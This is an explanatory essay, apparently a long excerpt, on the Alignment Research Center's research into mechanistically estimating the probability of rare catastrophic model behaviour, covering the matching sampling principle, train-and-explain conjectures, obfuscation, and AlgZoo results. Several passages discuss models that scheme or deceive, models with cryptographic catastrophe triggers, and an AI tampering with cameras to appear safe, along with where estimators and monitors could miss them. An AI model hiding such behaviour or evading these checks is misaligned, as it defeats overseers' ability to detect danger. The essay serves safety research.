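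The Alignment Research Center supports the standard with what it calls an "existence proof". If the random guess is wrong for a trained network, the error comes from how training selected the weights, so a process that used no more compute than training had the information needed to correct it. The estimator should start with the random guess and revise it as training puts that information into the weights.

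The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be an algorithm that updates the estimator's advice after every gradient step.

### A formula with a planted solution

Suppose again that a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula. The formula has 50 variables and 300 clauses, each with three different variables.

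For randomly drawn clauses, the fair estimate of p treats them as independent and comes to (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, that is an average of 0.0045 solutions per formula, so at least 99.5% of these formulas have no solution and their true p is 0. The estimate is right only on average, but it is hard to improve much on it without searching for a solution.

Now suppose the process that produced the formula first chose a secret assignment and then accepted only clauses that this assignment makes true. The formula then has at least one solution, so p is at least 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the random guess is too low by a factor of more than 200.

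The finished formula may not reveal the difference. Careless planting does leave a trace. Seven of the eight sign patterns for a clause make it true, and each literal is true in four of those seven, so the signs agree with the secret assignment slightly more often than not. A more careful process can balance the signs. (With only 50 variables, a modern solver would probably find the solution anyway. The argument matters for formulas too large to solve.)

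Anyone who has the process's notes can make a much better estimate. If the notes include the secret assignment, one run of the model confirms that the assignment triggers a catastrophe. If they include only the planting rule, an estimator can still average over all the formulas the rule might have produced. If all seven permitted sign patterns are equally likely, such a formula has about 84 solutions on average, because assignments that differ from the secret one in only a few variables often work too. The fair estimate is then 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. It treats the formula as a typical planted one, whereas the first estimate treated it as a typical random one.

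The estimator can also make this correction gradually. Suppose training starts with a random formula and a secret assignment, and goes through the clauses in order. Whenever the assignment makes a clause false, training redraws that clause's signs until it is true. After 200 clauses, the average number of solutions has risen from 0.0045 to about 0.09, and the fair estimate of p has risen from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The remaining 100 clauses raise the estimate to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

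The sampling standard requires none of this, because it accepts an estimate of 0 for both formulas at any feasible number of runs. The gradient-descent standard is stricter here, because information that distinguishes the two formulas was available to the selection process.

### The train-and-explain version

The Alignment Research Center combines this idea with the sampling standard in the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle (MSP). A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, called the seed, and returns the parameters θ = T(s). In ordinary training, the seed determines the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed, so it can replay the training run and inspect every intermediate network, and returns an explanation π = E(s).

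ARC conjectures that every architecture M has a mechanistic estimator G such that, for every T, there is an E with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

For every tolerance ε, G must run in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²) and satisfy

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Here E with a subscript is an average, while E(s) is the output of the explaining algorithm. The error limit is the one from the repaired principle, except that it now averages over training seeds as well as contexts. (The statement also drops the limit on the length of π, though G can't read more of π than its own running time allows.)

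If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the developer pays for twice the computing. The Alignment Research Center calls this a 100% alignment tax (the extra cost of making a system safe) and considers it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The formula allows any constant factor, so an E that took ten times as long as T would also satisfy it, and the total computing would then be eleven times that of training alone. Running G takes additional computing in either case.

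The average over seeds matters because a developer may train a very large model only once. By Markov's inequality, the squared error exceeds 100 times the limit in at most 1% of training runs. But the conjecture gives no way to tell which runs those are. If a training process produced a dangerous model once in a million runs, G could fail on exactly those runs and still meet the limit.

The strength of the conjecture depends on the choice of T. If T just returns random weights, as in the case of random networks, E has no time to do anything nontrivial, so π might as well be empty. If T and E both have unlimited time, T can choose the worst possible weights for G and E can choose the most helpful explanation, which gives the version of the principle that only requires a suitable π to exist. ARC believes that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E with the same limit can find a good enough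 explanation.

However, the conjecture allows E to be chosen after T, so E may depend on T. If T ignores its seed and always returns the same network, E can have a perfect explanation of that network built in, even if nobody could have found it. In practice, developers would need a method that turns any training algorithm into a suitable explaining algorithm, and the conjecture does not imply that such a method exists.

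### When training searches for an unlucky network

Some facts about a network have no structural explanation but still result from training. ARC's example is the unlucky θ that a training process finds by trying many random values.

Suppose that each θ produces an independent random table of 1,024 outputs, each 0 or 1. The average of one table is typically within about 0.016 of 1/2. T draws 1,000 values of θ, computes the average for each, and keeps the highest, which will be about 0.551. This average is high because it is the most extreme of 1,000 random tables, not because of any pattern in the winning table.

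An estimator that has only θ, and has not yet checked any entries, should return 1/2. Its error will be about 0.05, roughly the same as a sampler's after 95 runs. But E has followed the search, so it can record in π that θ is the highest of 1,000 candidates. G can then return 0.551, with a typical error of about 0.0055. A sampler would need around 8,000 runs to match this.

G has to accept the claim without checking it, because repeating the search would mean evaluating 1,000 tables instead of one. The Alignment Research Center allows this, and adds that π should describe unusual randomness that training selected for, but not randomness that arose by accident.

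Two teams could have identical weights, one from a single random draw and the other from a long search. The true average output is the same for both, but the fair estimate before any checking is 0.5 for the first team and 0.551 for the second. The best estimate for a given amount of computation therefore depends on how the weights were found, even though the weights alone determine the true average.

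In a more extreme case, the weights might be useless without their history. Winer, in his overview for the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code except what running it would reveal. Most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program, which would include neural networks. If somebody obfuscated a model's weights, an analyst with only the finished weights could do no better than run the model, but an algorithm that had followed the process from the beginning would have had access to the structure before the obfuscation hid it.

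Winer therefore thinks it is necessary to monitor training, at least for estimates that must withstand an adversary. Monitoring must cover everything that shaped the weights. For example, a developer who starts from another company's published weights has no record of how that company selected them.

### The training record, the model's knowledge and the training signal

The phrase "as much as gradient descent knows" can mean several things. In the planted formula and the train-and-explain version, it means the estimator should use the training record, which is whatever information the process used to select the weights. But the Alignment Research Center originally hoped to compete with either the AI system or the training process, and the two may not have the same information.

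To match the AI system, the overseer should have every relevant fact that the model has learned. Winer calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive". He proposes that whenever the model learns a fact, the estimator's advice should incorporate it. The fact could be scientific, such as that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb for choosing moves in the board game Go. If a model's harmful plan depended on chemistry that no human knew, the estimate of p would still take that chemistry into account. Winer argues that extracting all these facts from a finished model is probably infeasible, but extracting them from the training process may be possible.

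The training record can contain more than the model has learned. For the planted formula, the record includes a solution. A model that only evaluates the formula can check a solution but may have no way to produce one.

A model can also work out things while it runs that never appeared in training. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier essay from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. Describing the rules takes about 200 bits, but if a model simulates a large random grid, the explanation for some regularity in the results might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be much longer than the description of the system it explains.

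ARC suggests searching for such patterns while the model runs. One example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Gliders affect the results only if the simulation is large enough for them to emerge often from random cells. A search that uses as much computing as the simulation should then find them about as quickly as they emerge. ARC's conjecture in the essay therefore allows the search for an explanation to use as much computing as both finding and running the model, rather than just finding it. Even this larger budget might not be enough to uncover all the information the model has, since a capable model may also predict which inputs it will receive after release.

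Matching gradient descent could also mean that an estimator's gradients improve the network at least as fast as those used in ordinary training, with the same amount of compute. Ordinary training computes its gradients from small batches of examples. Developers could instead use the gradient of an estimate of the loss, which the Alignment Research Center calls mechanistic training.

An accurate estimate of the loss does not guarantee a useful gradient. Suppose the estimate differs from the true loss by 0.001 × sin(10,000w), where w is one of the weights. The error is never larger than 0.001, but its slope can be as large as 10, which could be much larger than the slope of the loss. An estimator that meets the sampling standard for the loss could therefore be useless for training.

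The one direct comparison so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, involves very small networks. ARC's team trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They compared training on cumulant-propagation estimates with ordinary training that used a similar number of operations per step. Training on the estimates worked but was slightly less efficient. The team suggests this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The small widths may also have reduced efficiency, since cumulant propagation is much less accurate on narrow networks.

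Matching sampled gradients would be a weak safety guarantee in any case, because they contain no direct information about a catastrophe too rare to appear in the training examples. ARC is interested in mechanistic training because it hopes an estimator would detect how such a catastrophe could happen even though it never occurred in training.

### Does the standard escape the hardness results?

The gradient-descent standard avoids the usual hardness arguments because it does not require the estimator to find facts that nobody has computed. Deciding whether a large random formula has a solution is hard, but the process that generated the formula did not involve deciding this, so the independence estimate is good enough. A planted solution was already part of the process, so the estimator has to account for it but does not have to search for it.

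The same reasoning applies to cryptographic triggers. The Alignment Research Center mentions a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An estimator needs to detect that the model checks for the factors and then work out how likely the correct ones are under the input distribution D, but it doesn't need to find them.

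However, the standard assumes that explaining a model is no harder than finding it, and the existence proof does not establish this. The finished weights already determine p, so strictly speaking the estimator had all the information it needed but lacked an efficient way to use it. The planted formula makes this easy because the process records its secret assignment in a form that anyone can use. Gradient descent, however, leaves a record of many small changes, each expected to lower the loss on some batch of examples, with no explanation of what they do together. A complete record of training could therefore be as hard to interpret as the weights.

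The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a more direct argument for the assumption, based on the size of the search. Suppose T finds a model by trying random parameter settings until one works. If a suitable explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation should take no longer. If T instead makes small random changes and keeps those that help, the argument has to hold at every step. Whenever a small change improves the model, a change no larger than that must be enough to update the explanation. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thinks an argument that works for these local searches would very plausibly extend to it.

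The Game of Life shows that explanations are not always smaller than models, so ARC needs the additional search at run time. The argument also requires a way to score the candidate explanations that the search finds. The essay assumes that researchers will first define "explanation" formally and build a program that checks explanations. ARC has no such definition yet, and the train-and-explain version does not require G to be able to check π. E may still be able to use information from training that G lacks, but ARC has not specified what E should optimise.

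Suppose that an AI system can either keep people safe or tamper with the cameras so that people only appear safe. The Alignment Research Center suggests that if no efficient search can find an explanation that distinguishes these two kinds of action, then perhaps no efficient training process can learn to distinguish them either, even from perfectly labelled examples. The Center considers the two problems closely related, and reports no strong argument that either task is always feasible and no convincing counterexample. This connection is a good reason to study the assumption that an efficient search can find such explanations, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

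Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, also acknowledges that its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure in a model and turning it into advice for an estimator. He would consider good examples in simple models of computation a major success, and continued failure to find any "a huge red flag".

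## Can what training puts into a model be turned into an estimate?

The gradient-descent standard assumes that explaining a model is about as hard as finding it through training. In an earlier essay, the Alignment Research Center called the search for explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple argument that it should be tractable.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still sees this as the riskier part. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he thinks there is a less than even chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

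### The case from mathematics

Christiano argues for that claim from history. When a simulation of billiard balls or a search algorithm does something unexpected, people have nearly always worked out why. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, such as networks that solve maths problems. Christiano hopes it could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

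The claim is about how the work of explaining a phenomenon grows with the work of finding it, but history covers only small cases. Suppose that finding a phenomenon takes C steps and explaining it takes C^1.1. If the discovery took 10,000 steps, the explanation takes about 2.5 times as many, a difference nobody would notice in the history of mathematics. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the explanation takes about 400 times as many. With an exponent of 1.5, the ratio rises from 100 in the small case to 10 trillion in the large one.

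Some phenomena have also been much easier to notice than to explain. Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, gives the example of the Hadamard conjecture in his critical series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

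Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models that learned from real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but he puts it at about 0%.

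### Can finished weights hide their structure?

The main theoretical objection comes from indistinguishability obfuscation, which could scramble a network's weights beyond analysis. It guarantees that if two programs of equal length give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An estimator given only the obfuscated weights can therefore do no better than it could on the most confusingly written network with the same size and behaviour.

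This is consistent with the claim that explanations exist, because the original network is a good explanation of the obfuscated one, and anybody who had it could put it into π. But no efficient search could recover it from the finished weights. If such obfuscation is possible, explaining a network from its weights alone can be vastly harder than producing the network was.

There is no obvious reason why ordinary gradient descent would obfuscate anything, so it may be possible to understand many trained networks without knowing how they were trained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't rely on this, because it wants estimates that hold up even when something in a model is hidden. In his overview for ARC, Winer therefore wants the estimator's advice to come from monitoring training.

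Monitoring training would defeat deliberate scrambling, because the watcher could copy the readable version before it was scrambled, but gradient descent may never produce a readable version. Suppose a mechanism forms over 10,000 steps. A typical step adds a ten-thousandth of it, mixed with changes that depend on which examples were in the batch. The watcher has to recognise the mechanism before the mechanism does anything useful, or go back later and work out which changes mattered. It can replay the run from its seed, but with a compute budget comparable to that of training, it can do so only a fixed number of times.

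The watcher also has to follow training from the start. Matolcsi imagines ARC taking a finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only adapts a base model from 2024. He thinks ARC would accept that this could be fatal to its plans and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model.

So far, then, Winer's argument makes watching look necessary for a robust estimator, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

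### Which facts need an explanation?

Matolcsi's biggest fear about the search for explanations is that it could miss deception. An explanation of a network has to accept some things the network simply learned from its data as brute facts. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history. But the search could also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, even if the model is being deceptive.

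Other facts are somewhere in between. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. If the search rewards deeper explanations, it may exhaust its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reaches the parts of the model that matter for deception. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation and knew of no solution.

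In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now thinks that nothing inside a purely computational system should count as a brute fact. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. The explanation π should describe all the structure that training put into the network, so nobody has to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. π leaves out unstructured details, and the estimator covers more of them as its computing budget grows.

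That leaves facts about the outside world, where ARC prefers the simplest ones that are sufficient. For example, "Obama follows Barack" corresponds to a tiny set of a model's parameters. But the claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so Christiano argues that no machine-learning system would learn it as a hypothesis about its data.

Winer gives a simple case in which this division of labour reduces the error. Suppose we know that inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 but don't know its mean. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output over the resulting distribution. If the true mean is 0 and the model fails whenever its input exceeds 3, the failure rate is 0.135%. With 1,000 inputs, counting failures gives a typical error of 0.116 percentage points, while estimating the mean and then calculating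 the failure rate gives 0.014. The gain depends on the distribution actually being normal, and nobody has such a simple description of the requests people send to a chatbot.

Christiano's reply makes the goal clearer, but also harder to reach. ARC now needs a π that captures everything training built, rather than a rule for what to leave unexplained, and Christiano concedes that this makes the agenda look "a lot more ambitious". He also relies on simplicity to keep bad shortcuts out of the explanation. In an earlier exchange, Matolcsi had objected that a preference for simplicity does not necessarily eliminate scheming. The search would have to explain any scheming reliably, even when the scheming didn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that didn't affect it. Matolcsi told Christiano that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss the new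 plan.

Models that use outside tools raise a further problem, because explaining why a model succeeds with a Python interpreter, for example, requires knowing that the interpreter works. Christiano would learn such facts from data and take them as given when explaining the model. Matolcsi also worries about explanations that appeal to goals, such as expecting full supermarket shelves because competent staff want to keep them full. Suppose we explain an AI system's success at guarding a diamond in a vault by saying that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. This explanation fits equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Christiano accepts that if the system builds another AI to do the job, ARC's methods would not guarantee the new AI's alignment.

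Jacob Hilton came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the question of brute facts, because any realistic model learns from real data. He still thought the question would be easier to answer once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

### What ARC has explained so far

In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that when he worked at ARC, outsiders asked him what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and he had no answer. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, proposes that if training selected a model for low loss, explaining the model means producing a mechanistic estimate of that loss. In practice, ARC estimates the model's accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

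AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much cheaper than sampling |
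| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that matches sampling |

The second largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built network, every weight is +1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, its two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Its outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the larger output is always in the same position as the smaller number.

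The trained network does nearly the same. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and the network is a linear function in each. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so it can be wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. The calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

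ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It adds up the surprise, in bits, of every check in the explanation that had an unlikely result, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. A check that had a 50% chance of passing counts as one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. For the 10-parameter network, the close match between a₀ and a₁ contributes 22 bits, and the total is about 40. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many.

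Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks. The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and runs for 10 steps, so a single run involves 160 on-or-off choices, with up to 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations. At 32 bits each, the network's weights take up only 13,824 bits. An explanation that needs a one-bit check for each region would exceed this at 14,000 regions, so it would fail under surprise accounting. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks.

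In the 432-parameter network, ARC found five hidden neurons with a recognisable function. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Two others hold a similar maximum that leaves out a different recent number. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second largest. ARC built its 99% version on this idea, using 22 hidden neurons. But most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and it has no account of how the errors in its approximations add up. ARC therefore could not get an adequate estimate of accuracy from its partial understanding.

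Running this network on a thousand random inputs estimates its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimator would have to match that precision with roughly three million. Its performance would be averaged over slightly altered copies of the network so that one lucky answer doesn't count. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and would consider a solution a major research breakthrough.

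A participant in ARC's estimation contest has since claimed to calculate the network's accuracy exactly, matching a Monte Carlo estimate to six decimal places. An independent calculation would be unlikely to match so closely unless the estimate was based on tens of billions of inputs, so the calculation may have relied on the same samples. The participant has not published the code.

Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that explained several networks with different algorithmic tasks. ARC has explained two very small networks with the same task, largely by hand.

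### Training only the second layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress towards an automatic method on a narrower problem. In 2025 it described its work on networks with one very wide hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights, which combine the hidden neurons into a single output. The estimator must work for any values of the second-layer weights, but it may use an explanation π.

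Cumulant propagation, which carries means, covariances and a few higher-order correlations through the network, is unreliable here. It drops high-order terms because they are small in random networks, but training can produce second-layer weights that cancel the large terms and let the small ones add up.

Suppose, for example, that the weighted sum reaching the output neuron equals x₁x₂x₃, the product of three independent standard normal inputs, and that the output neuron applies ReLU. The product has mean 0 and variance 1, so a method that tracks only means and variances treats it as a standard normal variable and estimates an average output of 0.399. The true average is 0.254. Adding third-order cumulants does not help, because the product's third cumulant is 0, as it is for a normal variable. The two distributions first differ in the fourth cumulant, which is 24 for the product and 0 for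 a normal variable.

ARC instead approximates the weighted sum by a polynomial in the inputs and puts the polynomial's coefficients into π. With n₀ inputs, the degree-d coefficients form a table of n₀ᵈ entries. For 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tables up to degree 5 contain about 111,000 numbers in total, which fits easily within the length allowed for π. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables alongside gradient descent. This is plausible because the coefficients are weighted sums over the hidden neurons, so each change to the second-layer weights changes them in proportion.

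The estimator must then compute the average output from the coefficients, a step ARC had only partly solved. Each cumulant of the weighted sum is an infinite sum of products of the tables. The estimator has time to add up enough of these products by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is only large, it needs a way to identify which products it can ignore. ARC was unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice.

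Training both layers would be much harder, because the coefficients would no longer change in proportion to the weights. The tables also grow quickly with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the degree-5 table alone would have 10¹⁵ entries.

### Training on an estimate

ARC has also tried using a mechanistic estimate to train a network. In the mechanistic distillation experiment in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a student network learned to imitate a random teacher of a different width, but the method did not outperform ordinary training.

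Cumulant propagation can estimate such a loss because the two networks can run side by side as one wider network. If D is the difference between their outputs, the average of D² is D's variance plus the square of its mean, and the mean and variance are both low-order cumulants.

The experiment is a proof of concept for training on estimates, but it provides little evidence about Christiano's bet. The estimator worked from the student's current weights and received no advice about the structure those weights had acquired. A better test would give the estimator such advice, update it at every step, and measure whether the estimates stay accurate as the student moves away from its random start.

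### Separating structure from randomness

To write such advice, an explaining algorithm has to separate what training built from what is still random. The Alignment Research Center suggests describing a trained network's weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. In the example of x₁x₂x₃, the distribution might make each hidden neuron's second-layer weight proportional to the product of three of its first-layer weights, plus independent noise. This rule is short, and an estimator could use it to identify which high-order term to track. The estimator could then handle the noise with the methods that already work for random networks.

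Theorists have a way to measure this split. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, but the only important fact about them is that they are random. Sophistication counts only the structural part of a string's complexity, so coin flips have almost none. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which the given string is typical. Winer hopes that describing the right set would turn a worst-case network into an average case, which ARC has a better idea how to handle.

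A short description may not be a useful explanation, though. Suppose one network in a million has some property that a program can check. We could list all the networks with the property and identify ours by its place in the list, which saves about 20 bits compared with writing out its weights. This works even if nobody knows why the network has the property. But compiling the list would take far too long for an estimator, so ARC is interested in descriptions with a limit on their running time.

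Winer illustrates the trade-off with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle determine its weights completely. This description is very short, but using it means repeating the entire training run. The weights themselves are a long description, but they are ready to use. Winer suggests that advice might consist of a series of programs in between, each longer than the last and faster to run. He gives no example of such a program for AlphaZero. A similar description of a language model would also have to include its training data, or enough facts about the data to replace it.

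ARC doesn't think compression works quite as stated either. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. If the rest of the network depends on the result, an estimator may need a compressed description of that result rather than of the weights.

### The missing example

Winer's admission that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case still stands. The 10-parameter network is not a counterexample, because researchers explained it by hand after training, whereas the explanation needed to be built by an algorithm during training. In late September 2026, ARC's website listed no posts newer than Winer's overview, and so no later result on trained networks.

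Christiano has said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He also sees chess as a useful test, because its rules are known exactly and there is no outside data to model. Researchers would start with an estimator that is more accurate than sampling games at predicting how often White wins from a given position if both sides move at random. They would then use it to explain why a small chess network's evaluations correlate with the winners of those games. Christiano expects this to be very ambitious, and perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

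## Is matching sampling enough when the harmful event is rare?

The sampling standard compares squared errors, and for a rare event the squared error can be tiny even when the estimate is worthless. Consider an estimator that ignores the model and always answers 0. It misses the truth by p, so its squared error is p². Monte Carlo sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Answering 0 is at least as accurate as sampling whenever

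p² ≤ p(1 − p)/N, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/(N + 1).

The constant answer therefore meets the standard for every event with a probability below about 1/N.

If a catastrophe has probability p = 10⁻⁹ and the sampler runs the model N = 10⁶ times, its mean squared error is about 10⁻¹⁵. The square root of that is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 32 times p. Always answering 0 is wrong by exactly p, so its error is 32 times smaller, but neither method gives a useful estimate. In 999 attempts out of 1,000, the million runs include no catastrophe and the sampler also answers 0. In the remaining attempt, it usually finds one catastrophe and reports 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high.

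An estimator can meet the standard and still rank two models in the wrong order. With a million runs, an estimate of 0 meets the standard for a model whose true p is 10⁻⁹. For a much safer model, whose true p is 10⁻¹⁵, any estimate up to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ meets it. A developer who compared an estimate of 0 for the first model with one of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the second would release the more dangerous model.

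Asking for a smaller tolerance ε does not solve the problem. The matching sampling principle (MSP) covers every ε, but it allows the estimator as much time as sampling would need to reach the same accuracy. If the developer demands a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁹, that is the time needed for about 10¹¹ runs.

### A billion uses a day

Probabilities this small matter for a model that answers a billion requests a day:

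| p | Catastrophes at a billion uses a day | Relative error of sampling with a million runs | Runs needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 a day | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 a day | 32 | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 every 1,000 days | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |

A million test runs without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, that the probability p of a catastrophe per run is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. That would be reassuring for many products, but a model with p just below this limit would cause about 3,000 catastrophes a day if it ran a billion times a day.

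Training has the same blind spot. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that a model may process many more inputs after release than it did in training. If a single occurrence would be unacceptable, developers can't rely on training to make the behaviour rare enough. (The table also assumes that users' requests follow the distribution D.)

### What structure could add

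The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere should do far better than sampling on highly structured models. Its example is the detector with three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, for which about three million runs can replace 10¹⁸.

Three million runs, a million for each condition, are the bare minimum, since they give an average of one hit per condition. The chance that all three conditions get at least one hit is only about 25%, and otherwise the product is 0. The root-mean-square relative error is about 260%, which is worse than always answering 0. With ten times as many runs, the error falls to 58%, and the estimate is nearly always of the right order of magnitude. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ runs to do as well, 100 billion times as many.

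The example still uses sampling for each condition, so it doesn't meet ARC's requirement that an estimator be mechanistic. ARC adds that an estimator might do even better if it also took into account the structure of the conditions.

### Does matching everywhere imply doing better on structured models?

The example shows that structure can help greatly, but not that an estimator that meets the sampling standard will find and use it. The Alignment Research Center hopes and expects that it will, but offers no proof.

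For rare events, a simple change to an estimator shows that no proof can rely on the standard alone. We can modify any mechanistic estimator G that meets the standard so that it returns 0 whenever its answer would be below ε². If G's answer was below ε², its error limit implies that the true p is at most about 2.6ε². Answering 0 then gives a squared error of p², which is at most about 2.6 times the limit. Running G for about three times as long, with a correspondingly smaller tolerance, brings the error within the limit. The MSP ignores constant factors in running time, so the modified estimator still meets the standard.

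The altered estimator therefore still matches sampling on every model. It is also as mechanistic as G, since the new rule does not rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones. But it gives no information about any event much rarer than ε², no matter how much structure the model has.

Nobody would add such a rule on purpose, and ARC's expectation is about the estimators researchers will actually find. But an estimator could miss small probabilities less obviously. Cumulant propagation, for example, saves time by dropping terms too small to matter at the chosen tolerance. Those terms have little effect on the average output, but they may largely determine how often the output is extreme.

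ARC's intuition is that an estimator has to account for a network's structure to match sampling's accuracy. This is plausible for structure that changes the average by more than the sampling error. A mechanism that triggers a catastrophe once in a billion inputs changes the average by far less, so an estimator can miss it completely and still be as accurate as sampling.

### Matching every sampler

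A stricter standard would compare the estimator with better samplers, such as importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes catastrophes more common. To correct for this, it counts each catastrophe as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the two distributions. The expected value of these weighted results is still p.

Suppose a catastrophe requires one particular word at the end of the input, and that word appears there in one in a million inputs drawn from D. If it appears there in half the inputs drawn from Q, each hit counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred runs on inputs from Q then give an estimate with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling from D would need 100 million runs to be as accurate.

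Eric Neyman of ARC argues that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat any sophisticated sampler, because it can exploit the same structure in the function that lets the sampler do better than plain Monte Carlo. He also thinks this claim almost follows from the MSP, because the "network" can itself be a sampler, and the estimator would then have to match that sampler's error.

This would be a real improvement for rare events. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability h under Q, and that every run that produces one has the same weight, p/h. A single run then has a variance of p²(1/h − 1). With p = 10⁻⁹, h = 1% and a million runs, the relative error is about 1%, compared with 3,200% for plain sampling. An estimator that always answered 0 would have a relative error of 100%, so it would fail this standard even though it beats plain sampling.

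But by the same formula, the constant answer still passes whenever h is below about 1/N. The stricter standard therefore rules out this answer only where some sampler can find catastrophic inputs reasonably often, and there a red team could find them too. If the trigger is an input with a particular cryptographic hash, no feasible sampler will find it, so 0 is still an acceptable answer.

Neyman says "almost" because the argument has a gap. The MSP provides an estimator for each architecture, and each sampler counts as a different architecture, so the argument gives a separate estimator for each sampler rather than one that beats every sampler. Somebody would also have to invent the sampler first, and it must be right on average, which excludes several methods researchers have tried on language models.

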